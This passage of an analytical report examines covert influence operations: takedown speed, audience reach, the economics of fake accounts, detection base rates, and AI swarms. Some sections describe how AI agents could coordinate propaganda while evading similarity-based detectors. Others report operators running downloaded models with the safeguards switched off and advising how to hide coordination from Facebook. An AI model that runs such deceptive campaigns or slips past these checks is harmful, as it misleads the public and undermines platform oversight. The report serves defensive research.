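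Goldstein's team found only a small effect of this kind on Facebook, where removal prevented 22.0% of expected engagement for viral posts and 20.5% for the rest. But they counted only reactions to the removed post itself, so they would have missed most of the benefit that Schneider and Rizoiu describe.

One of the two assumptions behind the estimates of 29% and 13% is a long tail of late reactions. The typical half-life was 7.5 minutes for #climatescam and 14 minutes for #americafirst, so if reactions decayed exponentially, almost none would be left to prevent after a day. Schneider and Rizoiu instead used a power law, under which 14% and 19% of direct reactions come after the first 24 hours. They didn't measure the tail separately, though a long one is realistic for some tweets.

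They also assumed that the platform finds every harmful post in the chain and removes each one 24 hours after it appears. That would be difficult for a network that uses AI to reword the same message hundreds of times. (The choice of 24 hours came from their reading of the DSA, which according to Truong's team sets no fixed deadline and requires platforms to act "expeditiously".)

### Removing the account

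The studies so far measure how much exposure removal prevents for existing posts. Removing an account also prevents every post it would have published later, and for a long-running campaign, preventing those later posts is nearly all of the benefit.

Suppose a network publishes r posts a day and each would eventually get V views. After many days of steady posting, deleting everything prevents only about

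r × V × m

further views of existing posts, however long the network has been running. Leaving it online costs r × V views per day.

With ten posts a day, 1,000 views per post and m = 1 day, the network has published 2,000 posts by day 200 and received almost two million views. Deleting those posts prevents about 10,000 more views, or 0.5% of the total. If the operators would have continued for another 200 days, the takedown also prevents two million views of posts they had not yet written. Whenever the takedown happens, acting a day sooner would have prevented another 10,000 views. If the network is gaining followers, a day of delay allows more views late in the campaign than early on.

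Judging a network takedown by the old posts it removes can be very misleading. In January 2021 Facebook removed 12 entire news pages, whose roughly 3,500 recent posts had already drawn about 544,000 likes, comments and shares. Goldstein's team analysed these pages separately and didn't try to estimate what they would have published next, though preventing those future posts was probably the more important effect.

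Other accounts can take over some of the audience that banned accounts lose. Verdolotti and colleagues tested this in 30 simulated networks of 50,000 users each. On day 186 of 306, they banned the five accounts that a detection method ranked as the worst spreaders of low-quality content. They compared the result with the usual estimate of a ban's effect, which deletes the accounts' later posts from the records and assumes that everyone else would have behaved the same.

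The usual estimate was that the ban, using the best detection method, would cut the share of low-quality content by 7.5 percentage points. When the other users could react, the reduction was only 5.9 points, about 21% smaller, because they shared low-quality posts from other sources instead. With the second-best method, the reduction was 12% smaller than the usual estimate.

Which accounts were banned mattered far more than these reactions. A third method ranked accounts by how closely their sharing resembled that of others, a common sign of coordination. Banning its top five reduced low-quality content by less than half a percentage point. Coordinated accounts may be easy to recognise but contribute little to what people see. If so, removing them quickly would hardly reduce exposure. However, this result comes from banning five accounts in a simulation of vaccine tweets, and banning a whole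 network could have a larger effect.

The model did not include new accounts, so banned users could never return. Real operators often return with new accounts, as the Iranian network on Instagram did soon after Meta removed it. A takedown then prevents views only until the new accounts find an audience. If the network in the example needed 30 days to recover and had no views in the meantime, the takedown would prevent about 300,000 views instead of two million.

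## Do networks that stay up reach real people?

Most covert networks that researchers have examined reached few real people, even after months online. A few accounts and posts got most of the attention, and some of those drew millions of views.

### 705,864 tweets

In October 2022, Twitter gave researchers the tweets from six Chinese and Iranian networks. These tweets are the best historical baseline because they include failures as well as successes. DiResta, Cryst and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Inauthentic Networks Commenting on the US Midterms*, found that 84% of the tweets (592,333 of 705,864) had no likes. Real Americans dominated the conversations that the networks were trying to join.

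That percentage may make the networks look slightly less effective than they were, because the files include retweets, and a like on a retweet normally goes to the original tweet. One account in a Chinese network retweeted others more than 300 times a day.

Still, staying online wasn't enough to win an audience. Three accounts that posed as Floridians tweeted for about six months, and their most popular tweet got 78 likes. A network of 16 accounts with apparent links to Iran posted only 3.5% of the tweets but received about 1.36 million likes, or 55 per tweet. Its most successful persona, "Alicia Smith", had 24,319 followers and several dozen tweets with more than 5,000 engagements each. The persona used the hashtags of the "Follow-Back Resistance", a community of Trump opponents who follow one another to increase their numbers.

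Engagement counts can also understate contact with real people. Another persona with links to Iran, 10Votes, posed as a progressive advocacy group. It had 2,244 Twitter followers, and its best tweet drew 612 engagements. But the Senate candidate John Fetterman thanked it for its support in a reply, a Washington television station quoted one of its tweets, and genuine campaigns listed it as a partner. It was also very active on Reddit, where it appeared to moderate a political forum. The Reddit account was 20 months old and still online after Twitter had removed the network, so staying online that long may well have helped the persona reach real people.

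DiResta and colleagues credit Twitter's staff with stopping the six networks before they achieved significant reach. That may be true of some of the networks, but the Floridians had shown little sign of finding an audience before Twitter stopped them.

### Followers of the 2026 networks

The Chinese accounts that posted about American data centres seem to have done no better at reaching real people. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reconstructed some of the activity that X didn't disclose and found that it had essentially no audience, according to DiResta. OpenAI found no evidence that the part of the campaign it investigated had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. X and OpenAI both have a stake in the debate about AI, so Linvill's independent finding is especially useful.

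A Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, also failed to find an audience. According to the operator's own status report, described in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. The posts that survived did badly too. One YouTube channel had been online for a month when OpenAI checked it, and none of its videos about Takaichi had more than four views.

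Other networks attracted many more followers. The table shows the 12 networks for which Meta gave audience figures in August 2026. A dash means Meta gave no figure.

| Origin and target | Accounts, Pages and Groups removed | Page followers | Instagram followers | Advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia (fake think tank) → France, other Western countries | 24 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Ukraine, Bulgaria → Europe, US | 88 | – | 500 | – |
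| Russia (Social Design Agency) → EU, Ukraine | 21 | 1,300 | – | – |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) → Moldova, US, Ukraine, Africa | 144 | 8,000 | 900 | – |
| Russia → Hungary | 10 | 15,200 | – | $1,400 |
| Iran → Africa | 48 | 12,800 | 4,200 | – |
| Russia (ANO Dialog) → Armenia | 51 | 9,600 | 10,400 | – |
| Russia → Ukraine, Moldova, Middle East, Africa | 41 | 64,600 | – | $27,600 |
| Iran → US | 35 | – | 79,400 | – |
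| Iran → Azerbaijan | 118 | 23,600 | 77,200 | – |
| France, Spain → France, Africa | 38 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israel → eight countries | 1,263 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |

Some of these networks have a thousand times as many followers as others. AI use alone can't explain the difference, because they all used AI, and advertising doesn't explain it either. The fake think tank, the "International Burke Institute", had elaborate AI personas and an invented index of national sovereignty, but it spent at least $16 on advertising for every follower it had. The Iranian network aimed at Americans, which ran political meme accounts and tagged real journalists and politicians, had 79,400 followers, and Meta reports no advertising for it.

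### Why the counts mislead

Some of these followers are probably fake. Both the Israeli operation and the Iranian one aimed at Azerbaijan used fake accounts to boost their main ones. The Israeli operation's 1,044 Instagram accounts could make up only a tiny part of its 248,000 followers, but operators can also buy followers from outside the network. Meta doesn't estimate how many were real.

A Page can also have followers it gained under a previous owner. OpenAI found that a Russian operation's "Kenya Watchtower" Page was originally named "Farmtown5", which suggests that the operators acquired it from someone else.

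View counts have similar problems. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation into Russian operators who used bots to inflate the views of false posts before the US midterms. Some of the posts were AI-made clips of actors and musicians attacking Democrats. The NATO centre's tests showed that fake views on X are cheap.

Follower counts can also understate an audience, especially on TikTok, where most views come from recommendations. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that posted deepfakes of real influencers, mostly about the trade war between the US and Canada. Their videos were played 22.1 million times in three months, about 18 million of them on TikTok. The TikTok accounts had only about 30,500 followers in Canada and the US, where most of their followers were.

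The most useful figure would be the number of real people outside the network who saw its posts. Platforms can best estimate this number, but they rarely publish it.

### A scale for breakout

Without that figure, investigators often rank campaigns by how far they have spread, using a scale that Nimmo proposed in *The Breakout Scale* in 2020.

| Category | How far the campaign has spread |
|---|---|
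| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media repeat its material |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people repeat it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or includes a call for violence |

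The scale uses evidence that outsiders can see immediately. OpenAI put the Chinese campaign against US tariffs and technology policy in Category One because it did not spread beyond X and most of its posts got little or no engagement.

A higher category doesn't necessarily mean a bigger audience. OpenAI put a Russian operation in Africa at the low end of Category Four, although its largest known Facebook Page had about 3,000 followers. The operation had placed articles on African news sites under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. OpenAI put Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has 1.4 million subscribers, in Category Three because it saw no mainstream outlets repeating Rybar's material.

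*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale also misses campaigns that work through relationships. An operator who spends a year becoming a trusted member of one forum would rank at the bottom. SKEMA Publika's *Maps Without Destinations?* (2026) defines influence much more strictly, as a change in behaviour compared with what would have happened without the campaign. Follower counts and breakout categories can't establish such a change.

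### Posts that did break through

The deepfake network in Canada is strong evidence that covert campaigns can reach people outside their own networks. One story, about an invented "48-hour ultimatum" from Trump, had 5.1 million plays, or 23% of the network's total. Steel doesn't know what the network is for, but found no visible way for it to make money. All the accounts were still active on 11 November 2026, the day before publication.

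War can produce even larger audiences. In *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda*, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, describes two networks of roughly 20 X accounts each. Together they drew more than a billion views in the first month of the 2026 war, partly with AI-generated scenes of Iranian success. X removed some accounts during that month, but new ones appeared. Iranian embassies shared posts from one network, but ISD found no other sign that a state was involved.

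RRM Canada, a government unit that monitors foreign information operations, estimates that at least 83 million users saw an AI-made Lego-style video from Explosive Media, part of a state-linked Iranian network. The true number is probably higher, because platforms often removed the videos. This shows that AI-made propaganda can reach a mass audience, though Explosive Media isn't a clear example of a covert campaign because it posts under its own brand.

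Operators can also reach an existing audience by commenting on popular posts. One operation defended Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina. Its own Facebook Pages typically had a few hundred followers. After Rolling Stone Argentina published an article about Rudnev, the operators posted complaints under the magazine's unrelated posts about music, where one reader replied "eh????". OpenAI can't say how many of the magazine's readers saw the comments, and the Pages' follower counts don't measure that. The Iranian network aimed at Azerbaijan also commented on posts by real news outlets.

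### Does AI make propaganda more persuasive?

A campaign that reaches people may not persuade them. The Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 US election, but researchers still disagree about its effect, according to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of AI on a real operation. DC Weekly, a fake American news site with ties to Russia, used to copy articles from other outlets almost word for word. On 20 September 2023 it switched to rewriting them with OpenAI's GPT-3, with instructions about the political slant. The study analysed 22,889 articles from before and after the change.

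The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period, and it covered a wider range of topics. The researchers then showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from each period. Both sets made readers agree more with the articles' main claims. The AI-assisted articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Readers of both sets found the site equally credible.

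This is good evidence that AI can increase a campaign's output without making each article noticeably less persuasive. It's weaker evidence about influence, because the survey gave people articles most would never have seen and asked for their opinions immediately afterwards. Other changes at DC Weekly could also explain some of the extra output.

Stanford HAI's *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* describes an earlier experiment with 8,221 Americans that compared AI-written articles with real covert propaganda. Wack and colleagues interpret both its results and their own as evidence that the two are about equally persuasive.

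AI may also help a network that repeats one message many times, by rewording it. Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, showed each of 1,200 people identical posts, AI paraphrases or unrelated material. The paraphrases made people think more of the public agreed with the campaign's false story, but didn't significantly increase belief in it overall. Identical posts made people less willing to share the message, while paraphrases had no significant effect on sharing. However, direct comparisons of the two mostly found no significant difference.

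Newer experiments cited by Quelle and colleagues also found that AI-generated content can shift attitudes. But in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) still considers it an open question whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence public opinion.

### The few posts where delay matters most

If AI text is about as persuasive as the text it replaces, a campaign's success depends heavily on who posts it. OpenAI found a small natural experiment in the Rybar case, where a user generated seven tweets with a single prompt and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular tweet had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827.

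OpenAI concludes that follower count probably mattered more than the use of AI. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and six tweets is a very small sample, but the view counts are consistent with it. The top tweet had about 2,600 times as many views as the bottom one, but only about four times as many per follower.

Such large differences between posts are another reason average takedown latency is a poor guide to exposure. Suppose a network publishes 1,000 posts. If the platform leaves them online, ten will get 100,000 views each and the other 990 will get ten each. As before, views fade exponentially, and the average view comes one day after publication. The table compares two ways of removing the posts.

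| Ten popular posts removed after | Other 990 removed after | Average lifetime | Views prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 1 hour | 1.7 hours | 6% |
| 6 hours | 30 days | 29.7 days | 77% |

The platform with the much worse average prevents about 13 times as many views. Weighting each post's lifetime by its potential views compares the platforms more sensibly, giving 71 hours for the first and 13 for the second. In practice, a platform would have to estimate how many views the posts it removed early would have received.

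The same reasoning applies to accounts. Leaving the Takaichi channel online for another month would probably have done very little harm, while a day's delay on an account with 600,000 followers could expose many people. But small accounts can grow, so a platform that ignored them until they had an audience would give another account like Alicia Smith time to build one.

Speed also matters because a story can keep spreading after the account or site that started it is gone. DC Weekly helped spread a false story that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media. By then, taking down DC Weekly would have done little to stop it.

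## How does cheaper generation change the economics of detection?

Cheaper generation lets operators run more accounts at once and makes it profitable to run some that would once have lost money. But once content costs next to nothing, further price cuts hardly matter. The main factors are then the price of a working account and how long it lasts.

A small model shows why. It is only an illustration, since the value of an account to a propagandist is largely a guess.

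### How many accounts are online

If operators create c accounts a day and each lasts τ days on average, the number online settles, as with Google's YouTube channels, at

accounts online = c × τ

If operators create 100 accounts a day and each stays online for an average of 30 days, about 3,000 are online at any time. If AI helps them create 200 a day and the platform changes nothing, the number rises towards 6,000, reaching about 4,900 after a month. To keep it at 3,000, the platform has to halve the average lifetime to 15 days, which means removing about 6.7% of the accounts still online each day instead of 3.3%.

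Once the number of fake accounts online is steady, the platform removes as many per day as operators create. If operators double their output, removals also double, whether or not detection has improved. A platform that announces twice as many removals as last year may therefore have twice as many fake accounts online.

The model assumes that the platform can always remove the same share of accounts, however many there are. Automated filters can more or less do that, but human investigators can't. If a team can remove at most 100 accounts a day and operators create 200, the backlog grows by 100 a day and reaches 36,500 after a year. The networks in Meta's reports are often ones that filters missed and investigators had to find, so a large rise in volume could slow their removal the most.

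### How long an account has to last

Let v be what a day of an account's activity is worth to the operator, r the daily cost of its content, and a the cost of getting the account. The account pays for itself if

(v − r)τ > a

so the break-even lifetime is a/(v − r).

Suppose an account posts once a day and each post is worth 50 cents. The table uses the costs per post worked out earlier and two prices for a working account. The lower price, 38 cents, is the average cost of a successful Facebook verification when 21% of attempts work.

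| How the operator produces the daily post | Daily content cost (r) | Break-even lifetime, account costs $0.38 | Break-even lifetime, account costs $0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person writes it | $0.44 | 6.3 days | 12.7 days |
| AI writes, a person reviews | $0.20 | 30 hours | 61 hours |
| AI writes, nobody reviews | $0.02 | 19 hours | 38 hours |
| Content is free | $0 | 18 hours | 36 hours |

Switching from a human writer to AI with a reviewer cuts the break-even lifetime by 80%, but going from two cents a post to nothing cuts it by only 4%. As r falls towards zero, the break-even lifetime approaches a/v, which rises only if the account becomes more expensive or less valuable. Doubling the price of the account doubles the break-even lifetime in every row.

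The first big fall in content costs can also make an unprofitable account profitable. If a day's activity is worth 30 cents, an account using human-written posts at 44 cents each loses money however long it lasts. With unreviewed AI posts, the same account breaks even after 33 hours.

v is the least reliable number here. Advertising prices give a rough estimate of it, because an operator could buy views that way instead. The NATO centre paid 63 cents per thousand views, so 50 cents a day corresponds to about 800 views. The median tweet, with seven views after half an hour, would be worth less than half a cent, so an account that posted one such tweet a day would lose money even with unreviewed AI text. Many real accounts probably lose money too, unless they find an audience later or make up the loss by boosting other accounts.

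If a fake account is worth 50 cents a day to its operator, platforms remove it far too slowly to make it unprofitable. In the NATO centre's 2025 test, 18% of the fake accounts on X were still there after five weeks. Even if all the others had been removed as soon as the researchers used them, the mean lifetime would be more than six days, and an account breaks even after 19 hours. VKontakte comes closer. Its accounts cost far more, so they take about 1.7 days to break even, and it removed 96% of them, so their mean lifetime could be as short as 1.4 days.

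Accounts that never work also raise the price of those that do. The Jerusalem Post's *NYT*, a September 2026 summary of a New York Times investigation, describes IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that used AI agents to run social media accounts. IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, said the company bought 10,000 accounts but only about 1,000 were operational. If each account cost ten cents, each working account would cost a dollar, and one publishing unreviewed AI posts would have to stay online for about two days to break even. Platform enforcement may not explain the failures, however, because the seller could have delivered accounts that already didn't work.

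Waiting costs far more than either of these. If an account has to sit idle for w days before it is useful, and the platform removes accounts at a constant rate, only a share exp(−w/τ) of them survive the wait. The condition becomes

(v − r) τ exp(−w/τ) > a

With a 60-day wait and a 38-cent account, the break-even lifetime rises from 19 hours to 19 days. The formula probably overstates the benefit to the platform because it assumes that operators lose accounts at a constant rate. Dormant accounts, like the 575,000 in Pakistan, give filters little activity to detect, so operators may lose fewer of them during the wait.

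### What a false alarm costs

The defender pays for investigators' time and for mistakes. Both costs depend on how rare covert accounts are.

Suppose a platform has a billion accounts, of which 100,000 are covert. Its detector catches 99% of the covert accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the genuine ones. It therefore flags 99,000 covert accounts and about a million genuine ones, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts are covert. If the platform suspended every flagged account, it would silence about ten genuine users for every covert account it removed. If people reviewed the flagged accounts instead, at ten minutes each, they would need about 183,000 hours, or roughly a year of work for 100 investigators.

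For half of the flagged accounts to be covert, the detector would need a false-alarm rate ten times lower. Adding a second test that uses different evidence is usually easier. If that test confirms 90% of the covert accounts on the list of flagged accounts and only 1% of the genuine ones, the list shrinks to about 99,000 accounts, of which 90% are covert, but the platform now misses 10,900 covert accounts instead of 1,000. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. If both react to enthusiastic people posting about the same event, they will wrongly flag many of the same users.

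When there are more fake accounts, each flag is more likely to be correct. With 200,000 covert accounts instead of 100,000, 17% of the original detector's flags are correct, but it also misses twice as many accounts.

Investigators can save a lot of time by examining a network instead of one account at a time. The gift-card fraud network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages, for example, ran on a few devices, each connected to many accounts. Meta also found coded strings in its posts, which the operators apparently used to track their campaigns as a marketing department would. Links like these can justify removing thousands of accounts together, whereas a judgement that a post sounds artificial applies only to that post.

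### Judging the text or judging the behaviour

Content-based detection relies on what an account posts, while behavioural detection relies on how it acts and what connects it to other accounts. AI has weakened content-based detection much more clearly than behavioural detection.

People are little or no better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, at recognising AI text. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites an accuracy of 50% to 52% and describes automated detection as unreliable too, especially for short texts.

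Software can do much better under favourable conditions. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) simulated Telegram using an AI model that wrote posts in the style of real channels. A simple classifier based on character sequences distinguished the AI posts from real ones with a score of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Part of that score came from changes in the news, since the classifier also distinguished earlier real posts from later ones with a score of 0.66. The classifier also had labelled examples from the one AI model it needed to recognise, which a platform facing unknown operators would not have.

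Even a perfect detector of AI text would not solve the problem, because genuine users write with AI too. On a platform with a billion accounts, these users must far outnumber covert operators. AI authorship is therefore weak evidence that the person behind a post is lying about who they are.

Meta says behavioural evidence still works against networks that use AI. It says it identified the networks in its August 2026 report through behavioural signals, technical indicators and analysis of the links between accounts, and argues that operators can't completely hide such signals, even with AI. But it expects the next phase of the contest to depend less on the quality of content than on "operational scale and adaptation speed", and describes the defenders' advantage as real but probably temporary.

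The evidence for Meta's claim is one-sided because its reports cover only the networks it caught. The reports do show that using AI isn't enough to escape detection, since all of those networks used it. At least one of them, the fake think tank, came to Meta's attention through a tip from OpenAI, so Meta's own signals may not have been the first to expose it.

The same report describes some cases that are hard to detect from behaviour alone. Besides the dormant accounts in Pakistan, Meta found about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescuers. They posted distressing videos and let real people spread them, so they needed few of the follows and messages that Meta normally uses to connect accounts. Meta's new detection method for this kind of fraud combines signs of coordination with requests for donations and links to outside payment sites,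 so it relies partly on content.

### Can AI agents hide that they are working together?

The main case against Meta's optimism concerns AI swarms. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, and adapt as people and platforms respond. The agents need little human supervision and can work on several platforms. Science published the article in its Policy Forum section in January 2026 (City St George's, *AI swarms could fake public consensus*).

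Existing methods mostly look for accounts whose activity is too similar to be a coincidence. Schroeder and colleagues argue that there is less similarity to find if every agent has its own voice and daily rhythm. They also point out that genuine grassroots coordination often comes in bursts, which makes it hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. A detector sensitive enough to catch a careful swarm might therefore also flag a real protest. Olejnik and colleagues agree that such a campaign can't be detected from isolated messages, and suggest looking at how accounts divide up roles and respond to feedback over time.

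This is a plausible account of what the technology could do, but the article did not test any detector. Its conclusion about defence is less gloomy than its title. The researchers recommend constant monitoring for statistically unusual coordination. They think no defence will stop every campaign, so the aim should be to make campaigns more expensive and more likely to be caught. In the model, this means raising a and lowering τ.

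In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network with ten AI operators and 40 ordinary users, also played by AI. The operators had to promote a political candidate and a hashtag, but nobody told them how to coordinate. In one version they knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met regularly to vote on a strategy.

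In a USC study, AI agents coordinated propaganda campaigns without human direction, and knowing who their teammates were worked almost as well as holding meetings. Once they knew, the share of their reposts that went to one another's posts rose from 82% to 96%. *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports co-author Luca Luceri's conclusion that disinformation campaigns "could soon be fully automated, faster, and much harder to detect".

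The experiment supports the first two parts of that conclusion better than the third. On a scale where 1 means identical, the operators' posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for ordinary users. Their reposts also overlapped about three times as much, so these agents would have been easy to find. They had no instructions to hide, and a real operator's agents might be harder to detect. But Ballon reports that the researchers think platforms could catch such networks by examining how accounts behave together, which is close to what Meta says.

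However, Cyabra found for the NATO centre that newer bots write comments to suit each discussion, which suggests that they are getting harder to spot. Cyabra sells detection, so it benefits if customers believe this. Its product also depends on some of the signs that AI may erode. The eight signals it lists include posts that cluster tightly in time and text that accounts reuse word for word or nearly so.

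### A test with known answers

Antonakaki and Ioannidis provide the most direct evidence on this dispute. They collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran between March and August 2025. They then added AI-written campaigns to this dataset, without posting anything on Telegram. Each campaign consisted of five to 20 invented channels that pushed a fictional story and published ordinary posts as cover. Because the researchers knew which channels belonged to each campaign, they could score five kinds of detector.

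The three traditional detectors looked for identical text, shared links and synchronised posting. Each worked very well on campaigns that showed the pattern it looked for and roughly as well as guessing on the rest. A detector that compared the meaning of posts did far better, finding every campaign that pushed its story often, including those that mixed Russian and English.

For quieter campaigns, the detector still ranked campaign channels above most of the real ones, with scores of 0.87 and 0.94. But on average, at most one of the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious belonged to the campaign. This is the base-rate problem again, even though campaign channels made up about 5% of the total, which makes them much easier to find than if they were one in 10,000.

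The false alarms also fell unevenly across types of channel. With the detector set to catch 80% of the channels in the hardest campaign, it wrongly flagged 16.6% of real channels on average. It flagged 30% of channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. During the war, a detector that compared wording flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli percentages are unreliable because there were only eight such channels. Still, a platform that acted on either detector's results would look politically biased, against a different group in each case.

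A false-alarm rate of 16.6% would be unworkable on a large platform. If 100,000 of a billion accounts were covert, about one flag in 2,000 would be correct. Even at 0.3%, the detector's worst rate against the louder campaigns, less than 3% of flags would be correct. These figures are only a rough guide because Telegram channels aren't typical social media accounts, but they suggest that similarity between posts can help identify accounts to investigate and can rarely confirm that they are covert.

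The detectors used only what anyone can see on Telegram. Meta also has login, device, payment and registration data, so its claim could be true even though public signals failed in this test. Avoiding detection through that private data costs more than disguising public posts. An AI model can reword a post for a fraction of a cent, but keeping 1,000 accounts from being linked takes separate phone numbers, devices and connections, which the operator has to pay for account by account. In the cost model, these expenses belong to a, the cost that still matters when content is free.

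If that is right, AI hurts outside researchers more than it hurts platforms. These researchers mostly rely on public posts, so they may find fewer networks, and fewer people will check what the platforms say.

Ordinary users' use of AI may make campaigns harder to detect. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis put their campaigns into the simulated Telegram, where AI wrote everything, none of the detectors worked. The ordinary channels there were about 40 times as similar to one another as real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. Some ordinary channels also retold the campaign's story in their own words, which made them look like members. The simulation exaggerates the problem because a single AI model wrote for every channel. Real users write with several models, and many don't use AI at all, but ordinary posts could still become more alike as more people use it.

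### Agents in real campaigns

The New York Times reported that Iran, China and two Israeli companies had used AI agents for every stage of a campaign, from opening accounts to coordinating their messages. A month earlier, Meta had said it had not yet seen extensive use of AI agents. According to *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), a reposted copy of the Times story, the agents ran on open Chinese models that the operators had downloaded, usually with the safeguards switched off. The sources were mostly US officials, who spoke anonymously, and security researchers.

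The two sources may be compatible. The Iranian agents posed as Americans in big cities, spread memes, tagged journalists and politicians, and attracted nearly 80,000 followers. That closely matches the Iranian network in Meta's report, which had 35 accounts and Pages and 79,400 Instagram followers, though neither source links the two. If they are the same, Meta caught a network that agents ran, but it was too small to count as large-scale use.

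The agents weren't very good at hiding, either. The Times's sources called the campaigns crude, and both platforms and US intelligence noticed IntelEye's activity. A US official told the paper that IntelEye's agents had created thousands of accounts that commented on Israel's coming election. Sellek denied running an influence campaign and described the work as research into how people could misuse AI models. The Jerusalem Post reports that he also said the agents' comments had not been very successful at boosting engagement.

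None of these campaigns clearly qualifies as a swarm. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, wrote in October that there was still no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence campaigns at scale. They distinguish swarms, which adapt and divide up tasks among themselves, from networks of AI personas under central control. They expect teams of people and AI to appear before fully autonomous swarms. But like Meta, they can only consider campaigns that someone has found.

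### What AI does for defenders

AI also makes detection cheaper. In the base-rate example, checking 1.1 million flagged accounts by hand would take 100 people a year. If an AI model could check an account for ten cents, checking them all would cost about $110,000. Platforms could then afford to follow up much weaker leads, although the model would also make mistakes and someone would still have to handle appeals.

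The closest thing to a measurement of this comes from Meta, which says that AI that understands images lets its investigators identify violating content about ten times as fast in their work on terrorist and other dangerous organisations. In the base-rate example, a tenfold gain would reduce the checking to the work of ten people. Meta has also used language models to remove accounts automatically when one terrorist group tried to return.

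Meta also reports gains in areas less closely related to influence campaigns. Its detection systems contributed to a fall of more than 80% in user reports about the celebrities scammers impersonate most. Some of the scammers then switched to posing as local doctors, soldiers and financial advisers, whose identities are harder for victims to check, so the fall in reports overstates the fall in fraud. In software security, Meta says AI found four times as many serious flaws in one type of code as its traditional scanners did. All of these are the company's own figures, and none measures how quickly it finds a covert network.

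Speed of development may matter more than any of them. Suppose operators take time A to get around a new detection rule, and the platform then takes time D to build the next one. The platform has a working rule for a fraction A/(A + D) of the time.

| | Platform needs 6 months | Platform needs 1 month |
|---|---|---|
| Operators need 3 months | 33% | 75% |
| Operators need 1 week | 4% | 19% |

Meta built one AI-based detector in under a month, when such a project would normally have taken more than six months. That detector looks for hidden instructions that hijack AI systems, and covert networks may be harder to detect. But if AI sped up both sides by the amounts in the table, the platform would have a working rule 19% of the time instead of 33%, despite working six times as fast. Real platforms use many rules at once, so they aren't defenceless when one fails, but the table helps explain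 why Meta worries about how fast its opponents adapt.

Platforms also have a financial reason not to use these tools fully. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts inflate the activity figures that advertisers pay for, and Luceri warns that aggressive removal could shrink a platform's apparent number of users. A platform that loses money on each removal may tolerate a longer mean lifetime than its technology requires.

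## Can AI companies and shared leads bring removal forward?

AI companies sometimes spot a covert campaign while its operators are still planning it. In 2026, a tip from OpenAI led Meta to a Russian network. But a lead shortens a campaign only if the platform acts on it. When Meta published a list of suspicious X accounts in 2023, almost all of them were still online 11 weeks later.

### What an AI company can see

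A platform sees posts, logins and links between accounts, while an AI company sees the instructions its users type, the drafts they reject and any documents they paste in for editing.

The clearest example is the Chinese operation against Japan's prime minister. According to OpenAI, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan it, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without its help. The reports described a much larger programme with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts across scores of platforms. Its tactics included filing abusive complaints against dissidents' accounts and impersonating US officials.

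When the user first asked for a plan, a platform had nothing to find. A warning at that stage could in principle reduce the detection delay to zero, which the platform's own monitoring cannot do.

The Chinese operators who posted about American data centres also revealed their methods when they had ChatGPT polish their work reports, one of which was entirely about Facebook. According to OpenAI, that report recommended building believable everyday personas, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook wouldn't notice the coordination. The operators also asked for code to automate logins across several platforms. This material is probably more useful to a platform's investigators than the posts, because it shows which behavioural signals the operators are trying to hide. The report doesn't prove that the operators followed their own advice.

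An AI company also sees only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that the company had first written about a year earlier. The operators had come back to ChatGPT, but they also tried to make videos with other companies' AI tools, and those videos ended up on YouTube. None of the X accounts that falsely accused OpenAI of losing user data seem to have posted text from its models. OpenAI identified these accounts separately, then connected them to the operation partly because they kept interacting with accounts that had posted such text. Those interactions were publicly visible on X.

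### The fake institute

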